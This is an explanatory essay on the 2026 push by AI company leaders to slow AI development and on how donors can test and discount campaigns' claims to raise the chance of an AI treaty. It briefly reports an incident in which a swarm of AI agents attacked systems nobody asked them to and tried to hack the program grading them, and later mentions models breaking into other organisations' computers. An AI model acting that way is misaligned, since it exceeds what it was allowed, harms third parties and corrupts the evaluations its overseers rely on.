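Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He thought researchers saw the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

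Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million a day later. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising the company's products.

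At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records how the heads of other AI companies responded that day. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

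### What the companies promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, which is to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators could check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

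The other two steps were proposals for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News lists the international agreements Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing of models before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

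All four leaders endorsed a slower pace, but none set a limit. Two companies promised the same kind of outside inspection, which is minimal coordination.

### What was already under way

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. One Google signatory noted that Hassabis had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

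The White House was also working on AI safety, though not on a slowdown. In June, President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, Semafor reported. Officials discussed it with the companies on 4 August. The officials planned to vet models before release but not to publish the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

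Accidents had added to the concern. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading them. By 6 August, OpenAI had explained how the agents coordinated, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Public opinion had also turned against the industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites polls in which most Americans opposed data centres from about February or March 2026. By September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. In one survey 77% worried about electricity prices, so opposition to data centres is not the same as fear of extinction. But it gave politicians a reason to criticise AI companies seven weeks before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders's push to ban the most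 advanced AI was in the news by 3 September, five days before Coxon's post.

### From the resignation to the essay

Amodei gave two reasons for his call. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what more capable agents might do if they were just as badly aligned. Both reasons predate Coxon's resignation. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the title of his essay repeats the slogan of the statement he signed in July. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already likened the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

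Still, the essay went further than the July statement, in which employees had asked for the option of slowing down. Amodei wrote that companies must slow down. A chief executive has reasons not to credit a critic who has just resigned, so his account does not rule out Coxon's influence. He published the essay four days after Coxon resigned, when the head of his alignment science team was publicly agreeing with Coxon and silence would have been awkward.

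But four days is a short time to write such an essay and decide to let outsiders work inside the company. Amodei was probably already moving towards a statement like this, and the resignation brought it forward or made it bolder. Drafts from before 8 September would be strong evidence for this, just as private notes are in process tracing.

Earlier resignations suggest that a public warning isn't enough by itself. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later with a post much like Coxon's, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril". Lichtenberg gives Sharma's post roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million in all. According to Lichtenberg, more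 senior people than Coxon had made much the same case, and none of these departures drew a comparable political response.

Coxon had the advantage that his former colleagues confirmed what he said and much of the public was already angry with the industry. Lichtenberg also suggests that an "availability cascade" contributed. In this theory, from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and it spreads whether or not it is true. A cascade can start for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts first share a post. If that happened here, the next researcher who resigns should not expect the same result, however much Coxon achieved. With only one such success among about five cases, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

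Campaigners had already done some of the preparatory work, most clearly in Britain. Lichtenberg counts a Labour MP's proposal to ban "out-of-control" AI development among the reactions to Coxon. If that proposal was Alex Sobel's bill, it can't have been a reaction, because ControlAI had drafted the bill and Sobel introduced it on the day Coxon resigned. ControlAI had also briefed congressional offices in the United States. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, but that doesn't show a briefing influenced him.

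The employees' statement, which gave Amodei his slogan, is the clearest sign of an earlier project's influence. The statement may also have made it easier for him to publish, because he knew that senior staff at competing companies had signed the same text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge.

### From the essay to the endorsements

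The essay's connection to OpenAI's promise is clearer. Altman named Amodei, called the evaluators a great idea and adopted the same unusual measure within two and a half hours. OpenAI probably would not have announced the measure that day without the essay, though it might have done something similar later. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks.

Amodei thinks Anthropic often influences its competitors by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates might praise such practices just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about the practices.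 OpenAI's promise is better evidence for Amodei's claim than his account of recruitment, because anyone can check what Altman said and when.

The general endorsements are harder to attribute. Each leader may have spoken once enough others had, but the same endorsements could equally have appeared within those nine hours if the leaders already agreed and were waiting for someone to go first. Altman gave some evidence of already agreeing on the Friday, a day before the essay appeared, when he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis had also previously supported having the ability to slow down.

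The essay may have changed Musk's public position more than Altman's or Hassabis's, since according to Berkowitz he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But in 2023 Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what his company will do.

The executives may also have acted out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first could have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued that the companies feared being sued over a damaging cyberattack. If fear of Congress explains the endorsements, voters and legislators deserve much of the credit, and the executives might have said similar things before the election without Amodei's essay.

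### How Washington responded

On 13 September Trump told reporters the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. A day later Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported.

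Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission. His challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, since any of them could slow down alone. But it ignores their stated reason for wanting coordination, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

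*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. The ban Sanders proposed later in September had little chance of passing. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible legislation. He wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening the companies' liability for harm.

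The companies did reach a joint agreement, on Trump's terms. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
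2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, creates no new legal requirements and doesn't limit the pace of development.

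Amodei later wrote that the steps recommended in the accord were similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor can check the controls without having an employee's access, so these steps fall short of what Anthropic promised. The accord could also plausibly have come about without the essay. The White House had been working with the companies on voluntary reviews since the summer, and the language about models breaking into other systems follows incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

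The essay and the endorsements could still have made it easier to bring six competitors together. They could also have led Trump to offer self-policing as an alternative to the laws Amodei wanted, in which case they may have helped reduce pressure for those laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the goal as achieved.

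Another response made coordination legally riskier for the companies. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development at their customers' expense, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Even if the suit fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage public statements that let each company know what the others are willing to do. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption before it works on safety, but joint limits on the pace of development carry more legal risk than one company's own precautions.

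### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei added two measures. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who draws partly on a Reuters report.

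These are real changes in conduct, but small by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period and the later training run would together delay the full automation of AI research by less than a twentieth of a year. The 14 days are also less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

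Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the shares would have been more likely to fall if investors had expected the measures to cost the company much.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks.

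Mowshowitz objects more broadly to Amodei's argument that Anthropic is better able to pull other companies towards safer practices when it is ahead. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, its example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence with precautions that won't be enough.

Anthropic defends the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step. Besides getting the practice that Lifland values, the company would learn how burdensome such a wait is, which could help legislators set a realistic requirement.

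OpenAI's conduct is mixed. It gave up a stock market listing in 2026, a costly step, but a company can stay private and still develop AI quickly. On the day of the White House accord, it released a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. According to Basu, The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

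### How large a shift?

The strongest evidence is for the essay's influence on what other AI companies said and promised. The essay probably added tens of percentage points to the chance that OpenAI would promise embedded evaluators by the end of 2026. It may have added as much to the chance that all four leaders would publicly endorse a slower pace by then, though rising political pressure makes that less certain.

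The resignation probably mattered less than Amodei's essay, because it worked partly through the essay, which he might have published anyway. Some invented figures illustrate the difference. If, on 7 September, there was a 70% chance that he would publish such an essay by the end of the year, and the resignation raised it to 90%, then it made the essay 20 percentage points more likely. If OpenAI had a 75% chance of promising embedded evaluators by then with the essay and a 25% chance without it, the essay added 50 points to the chance of that promise. The resignation added 20% of those 50 points, or 10 points. It would deserve more credit if it also influenced Altman directly. Altman gave his interview to Fortune three days after Coxon's post.

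The effect on binding rules is likely to be much smaller. Suppose OpenAI's promise raised the chance of a binding American limit on the pace of AI by 2030 from 10% to 12%, perhaps because evaluators already inside the companies would make a limit easier to enforce. The essay would then have added 1 percentage point through the promise, and the resignation 0.2. The lawsuit, or an accord that reduced the demand for legislation, could cancel gains of that size. The essay and the resignation could also have had a larger effect by changing legislators' minds, but there was little sign of this in Congress by the end of November.

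The record doesn't support any particular shift in the chance of an agreement between the United States and China. Berkowitz found no similar change of attitude among Chinese developers. The two governments set up their channel for AI incidents in September, but it came out of a state visit, which diplomats normally prepare well in advance. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

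## How should a claimed shift be tested and discounted?

Nobody will ever find out whether Amodei's essay raised the chance of a binding limit on AI by 1 percentage point or by a tenth of that, because governments will negotiate a treaty on superintelligence a handful of times at most. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 14,700 cases with the project and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%. Bigger shifts need fewer cases, but a rise from 5% to 10% still takes about 430 in each group, and a rise from 1% to 10% takes about 100.

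### Testing the steps on the way

A donor can test a campaign's forecasts of the steps that are supposed to lead to a treaty, such as bills introduced, meetings held or commitments kept. This takes far fewer cases than testing the claimed shift directly. Suppose the campaign gives each of ten steps a 70% chance of happening over the next year, and only three happen. If the forecasts were right and the steps independent, the chance that three or fewer would happen was only about 1%, so the donor has good evidence that the campaign is overconfident.

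She also needs to know how much each step matters. A step's contribution is the increase in its chance multiplied by how much it raises the chance of the final outcome. If a campaign raises the chance that a G7 government formally proposes a ban from 10% to 30%, and such a proposal makes a ban 12 percentage points more likely, the campaign adds 2.4 points to the chance of a ban. If it raises the chance of a backbench bill from 20% to 90%, but the bill makes a ban only 0.2 points more likely, it adds 0.14 points. The campaign has far more control over the bill, which is one reason campaigns report so many steps of that kind.

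Past cases give some idea of the second number. British bills like Alex Sobel's rarely become law. Companies can drop their promises, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its commitment to pause, so a commitment a company has kept despite some disadvantage to itself is better evidence than a new announcement.

Researchers have also tried to measure which steps are worth watching. In interviews for *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much their own estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened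 or didn't.

A question's value of information depends on how far the forecaster expects the answer to change her mind, so a question about a shocking but almost impossible event scores low. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. One of these interview questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.13% for a popular question about restrictions on computing power.

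Eight people is a very small sample, and they made difficult forecasts quickly. But a donor could use the same method to forecast a treaty instead of extinction. Suppose she puts the chance of a ban at 5%. A joint statement by Trump and Xi calling for one might raise her estimate to 30%, but if she gives that statement a 1% chance, her estimate would move by only 0.5 percentage points on average. If a Senate hearing has a 40% chance, and her estimate would rise to 8% if it happened and fall to 3% if it didn't, the average move would be 2.4 points, so the hearing is the more useful event for her to watch for.

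### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. In a decision market, people bet on such forecasts. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if there is an AI treaty by 2030, with every buyer getting a refund if a foundation decides not to fund a certain campaign. A ticket price of $13 then implies a 13% chance of a treaty if the foundation funds the campaign. A second set of tickets is refunded if the foundation does fund it, and the foundation can compare the two prices.

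The gap between the prices can badly misstate the campaign's effect. Suppose the foundation will fund the campaign only if an influential senator agrees to sponsor the treaty. Without the campaign, the chance of a treaty is 12% if she agrees and 4% if she refuses, and the campaign would add 1 point either way. The tickets will then trade at $13 and $4. The gap is correct as a conditional forecast, because a treaty is 9 points more likely when the foundation funds the campaign. But 8 of those points come from the senator's decision. Better-informed traders would not narrow the gap, because they would lose money by moving either price.

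The foundation could fix the problem by letting a lottery decide the funding in one case out of twenty and cancelling all bets in the other nineteen. Traders could then infer nothing about the senator from the funding decision. If she had a 25% chance of agreeing, the two prices would be $7 and $6, which gives the correct 1-point gap. But few people would tie up money for years in a bet with a 95% chance of being cancelled, and in a market with few traders, a 1-point gap could easily be noise. A campaign hoping for $50 million would also have a strong motive to buy tickets itself.

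FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* proposes a different solution, which is to treat a conditional forecast as causal if one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. Its example is a policymaker deciding whether to back a pause in training the most advanced AI. The first two conditions matter most. If the forecaster already knows everything the policymaker knows, her choice reveals nothing more about the world. A campaign with several large donors fails the first condition, because each donor's decision is evidence of what the others think.

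Forecasters can also estimate a policy's effect directly. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how specific policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, the median expert put the chance of a large-scale nuclear event by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The most promising policy was a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis. A similar survey on AI treaties would give donors a better estimate than one campaign's guess, but it would still rest on opinions about effects that nobody has observed.

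It would also show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes bringing together 22 people with opposing views of the danger to look for questions that would explain their disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further and treating one person's conditional forecasts as a model that others can fill in with their own numbers. A donor could put her own numbers on ControlAI's six barriers, and if she and ControlAI differed only on the last one, they could focus their discussion there.

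### How well do people judge small chances?

Scoring rules hardly penalise mistakes about small probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 1% will average 0.0099, and one who always answers 2% will average 0.0100, which is only 1% worse even though every forecast is twice the true rate.

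In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Accuracy had not settled the disagreement by mid-2025 either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by then.

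Even a clear winner on those questions might be no better at judging tiny risks. If 38 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 68% chance that none happened. If each had a 2% chance, the chance that none happened would still be 46%. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without anybody noticing. The wording of a question also matters. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for a percentage or for odds.

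AI forecasters don't solve this yet. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse on prediction-market questions than the market price they started with, and none reliably beat it. A forecaster can score well largely by copying the market price, but there is no such price to copy for the effect of ControlAI's budget.

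Some critics of forecasting, including the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, would rather protect against catastrophic errors than estimate their chances. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) questions whether anyone can justify extreme precautions without at least a tacit judgement of how likely the catastrophe is. A donor who refuses to put a number on a campaign's effect but funds it anyway has likewise implicitly judged that the effect is large enough to justify the funding.

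### Why the best-looking claim is probably too high

Suppose a donor asks thirty groups how much they would raise the chance of a treaty, and funds the one with the highest figure. That group will probably raise the chance by less than it estimated, because every estimate contains some error and the highest one is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased.

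In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the option that looks best is then too high by 0.85 on average. Real differences between the options reduce this error, because luck is less likely to decide which one looks best. If each option is better than the next by 1, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation.

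The donor may still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one, and that the mistake is believing that estimate. Gelman and two colleagues studied the same problem in decision trees, where someone makes choices at several later points. If a planner assumes that she will choose whichever tactic looks best at each point, and values it at its estimate, she will overestimate the whole plan. A campaign that expects to switch to the most promising country each year can make this mistake.

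When some estimates are much rougher than others, the curse can also lead to worse choices. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulated 30 charities whose true effects had the same spread, 100 lives per million dollars. The error in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the other half. The charity with the highest estimate came from the rougher half 93% of the time, and was usually not the best one. A donor who ignored the rougher half would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

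Claims about AI treaties all belong in the rougher half. The ones that reach a donor have also been selected, since a group that privately estimated its effect at 0.01 points is unlikely to put that in a fundraising appeal. If all the estimates share an error, such as too much optimism about China, the ranking may still be correct, but every number will be too high.

### A worked discount

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, proposed a correction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The mathematics came from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The donor starts with a prior, which is what she would expect of such a project before hearing its claim. She then takes an average of the prior and the claim, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The weight on the claim is

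weight = (spread of the prior)² / [(spread of the prior)² + (error of the claim)²]

where both the spread and the error are standard deviations.

Suppose the donor thinks that projects of this kind add 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A campaign claims to add 5 points, which matches ControlAI's 10% if the chance of a ban is otherwise 5%. She judges that the claim's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. She therefore gives the claim a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 9), or 2.7%, and her revised estimate is 0.1 + 0.027 × 4.9, or about 0.23 points. This is more than double her original estimate but less than 5% of what the campaign claimed.

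A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of the first one's errors. Two independent claims of 5 points, each with an error of 3 points, would raise her figure to 0.36. The two matching guesses behind ControlAI's 10% would help much less, because they came from people working on the same plan.

Karnofsky applies the formula to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get them. Even if we assume a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty, a big enough threat will still outweigh the money. Karnofsky instead assumes that the error grows with the claim. With a prior of 0 and a spread of 1, a claim of size X whose error is also X has a revised value of X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Above 1, a larger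 claim has a smaller revised value. According to a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found something similar in competitions, where the top performers are not the most impressive when extreme results are a sign of unreliability.

In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Ord agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but not with assuming a bell curve in every case. A bell curve makes very large effects practically impossible. If the average project adds 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an effect of 5 points is almost ten standard deviations above the average, and the donor would need overwhelming evidence to believe in one. The history of the Nunn-Lugar programme suggests that such effects are rare, but not as rare as a bell curve implies.

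Suppose instead that a small share of projects are exceptional, with an average effect of 5 points and a spread of 3, and that the rest are as before. The revised estimates for a claim of 5 points are:

| Prior | Claim with an error of 3 points | Claim with an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptional projects | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 1 project in 100 is exceptional | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 1 project in 20 is exceptional | 0.81 | 5.0 |

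Allowing for rare successes matters enormously for a precise claim but little for a rough one, because an estimation error could easily have produced the same rough claim for an ordinary project. A donor who believes in exceptional projects therefore has a good reason to fund an investigation before she funds the project. But nobody knows how to estimate a campaign's effect on a treaty to within 1 point, so most claims will stay in the middle column.

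The donor also has to choose a prior, and people can reasonably disagree about it. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, took a published estimate that a charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that only 5% of similar charities did better. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost, the typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they span a factor of only 10, it needs $260. Barry thought this was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that had taken the published estimates more literally.

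### Calculation, track record or portfolio

People who choose between projects generally take one of three approaches. Some calculate the expected value of each project and fund the highest. Others look for a good track record and success in comparable cases. A third group funds many long shots and expects most of them to fail.

Calculation is most useful when it exposes an assumption everyone had overlooked. Without it, few readers would notice that ControlAI's estimate has no baseline. It also lets two people who disagree about China agree on everything else. But it can give a wild guess the same standing as a careful measurement. Karnofsky imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses that giving $1,000 to medical research might save two lives. If she follows the larger number, she lets the child drown. If donors reasoned this way, charities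 would also learn that an optimistic theory can attract more money than published results.

Ord answered that these are mistakes in calculating expected value, not reasons to stop maximising it. Amodei, in the same discussion, thought this missed the practical point. He accepted expected value as a goal but argued that writing down explicit probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to reach it, because the numbers are too hard to work out and rules of thumb do better. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a related approach, "cluster thinking", in which the less sure people are of the reasoning behind an action, the more they hesitate to take it. Under this approach, two projects with the same final probability can deserve different treatment.

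A track record is much harder to invent than a probability. GiveWell prefers charities with strong evidence behind them, and its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes serious flaws it found in a well-known set of estimates of how much good aid does per dollar. The website BeerAdvocate gives longer records more weight by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones. If the average across beers is 3.66, a beer with three perfect scores of 5 gets 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. A new campaign with one spectacular success should likewise be rated much closer to the average than that success alone would suggest.

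A treaty on superintelligence would be the first of its kind, so a funder who required a record of winning such treaties could never fund anyone. A funder that strict would probably have turned down the Pugwash conferences in 1957. One who accepts looser comparisons has to decide which ones count. ControlAI looks impressive next to other groups that recruit British politicians, but much less so next to campaigns that tried to get the great powers to give up a weapon.

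The case for a portfolio is that a few successes can make up for the other grants. If a funder makes 50 grants, each with a 2% chance of raising the probability of a treaty by 10 points, each grant adds 0.2 points on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. One reader of ControlAI's plan argued more boldly that when the odds are against you, a few large bets can be better than many small, cautious ones, which lose slowly. That advice suits a gambler, who can lose only the stake, but a reckless campaign can leave governments less willing to cooperate than before.

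It is also very hard to show that a portfolio has failed. Suppose the funder's grants really have only a 0.5% chance each. After 50 failures, a donor who had thought the two rates equally likely should be just 68% confident in the lower one, and the funder can still say that most grants were supposed to fail. Failure is even harder to show for AI treaties, because a funder can't observe whether the chance of a treaty has risen by 10 points. The grants may also depend on the same few governments, and so tend to succeed or fail together. A funder who takes this approach should at least write down in advance what would count as a success and how many successes it expects in ten years.

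### Very small chances of enormous value

One reader of ControlAI's plan put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1% to 5%, multiplied it by the world's annual economic output of $111 trillion, and concluded that spending at least $1.1 trillion would be rational. The product measures how much is at risk, but a donor also needs to know how much her money would reduce that risk, because spending that doesn't reduce it isn't justified, however large the risk is.

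Even when people include the effect of the money, large stakes can make almost any project look worthwhile. Suppose ControlAI spends $250 million over five years, a ban would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points, and donors could otherwise save a life for about $5,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, ControlAI would need to raise the chance of a ban by about 0.006 percentage points to save more lives than those donations would. If donors also count 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the necessary shift is more than a million times smaller.

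At that scale, the probability no longer affects the donor's conclusion. She would reach the same one whether the campaign was brilliant or hopeless, and for any other project that mentioned extinction. She also cannot tell such a tiny positive shift from a tiny negative one, which brings back the problem of cluelessness.

However, a donor can't ignore all small chances. If everybody disregarded chances below one in a million, nobody would vote in a national election, although together the voters decide it. The one-in-ten-million estimate of the chance of a decisive vote is worth taking seriously because it would change if the polls did. The donor can apply the same test to a claim about a treaty. If nothing she could learn about the campaign, its opponents or China would change her decision, she is relying on the size of the stakes alone. ControlAI's 10% is large enough that an error in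 it could matter.

### Switching a project on and off in a model

An analyst can clear up some of the confusion about conditional forecasts by drawing a causal network. Each event is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives each event's probabilities conditional on its causes. In the earlier example, one arrow runs from the senator's decision to the foundation's, and arrows run from both to the treaty.

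To find the effect of funding, the analyst sets it to "on" in the network and deletes the arrow leading into it. The senator's chance of agreeing then stays at 25% whatever the foundation does. With the funding on, the chance of a treaty is 0.25 × 13% + 0.75 × 5%, or 7%. With it off, the chance is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4%, or 6%. The 1-point difference matches the lottery's answer, without anyone having to run a lottery, but only because the analyst included the senator in the network. Without her, the network would have given the misleading 9 points, with no sign that anything was missing.

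*The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, the opening chapter of a thesis, proposes using language models to build such networks from the writings of AI safety researchers. Building one by hand takes experts dozens of hours, so few views are ever modeled this way. With many networks, an analyst could apply the same policy in each and see whether it helps under all the competing views or only under its author's. The thesis also proposes updating the probabilities from prediction markets. Its system extracted the structure of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument about power-seeking AI.

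The thesis's final chapter, *Toward Coordinated AI Governance*, lists three weaknesses of the method: the numbers can create false precision, standard networks handle correlated causes badly, and politics and institutions are hard to represent as arrows in a network. These weaknesses mostly affect the part that matters to a donor, which is how a minister would respond to a campaign.

Another method, robust decision making, doesn't require a best guess. Analysts generate thousands of scenarios by varying every uncertain assumption, run a plan through all of them, and look for what the failures have in common. They might find that a campaign for a ban fails in nearly every scenario where superintelligence arrives within three years, or where China has its own supply of advanced chips. The campaign can then prepare a different plan and decide in advance which events would trigger it. But the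 share of scenarios in which a plan works isn't its chance of success, because that share depends on which scenarios the analysts include. Adding a thousand scenarios with a friendly China, for example, would raise the share without changing the plan's actual chance of success.

### Questions to put to a claim

A donor who has an afternoon rather than a research team can get a long way with six questions:

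1. What exactly is supposed to happen, and by when?
2. How likely is it without the project?
3. How strongly would the project have to change the odds, and has anything similar done that before?
4. How did this claim reach me, and what happened to the less impressive ones?
5. How could the project backfire?
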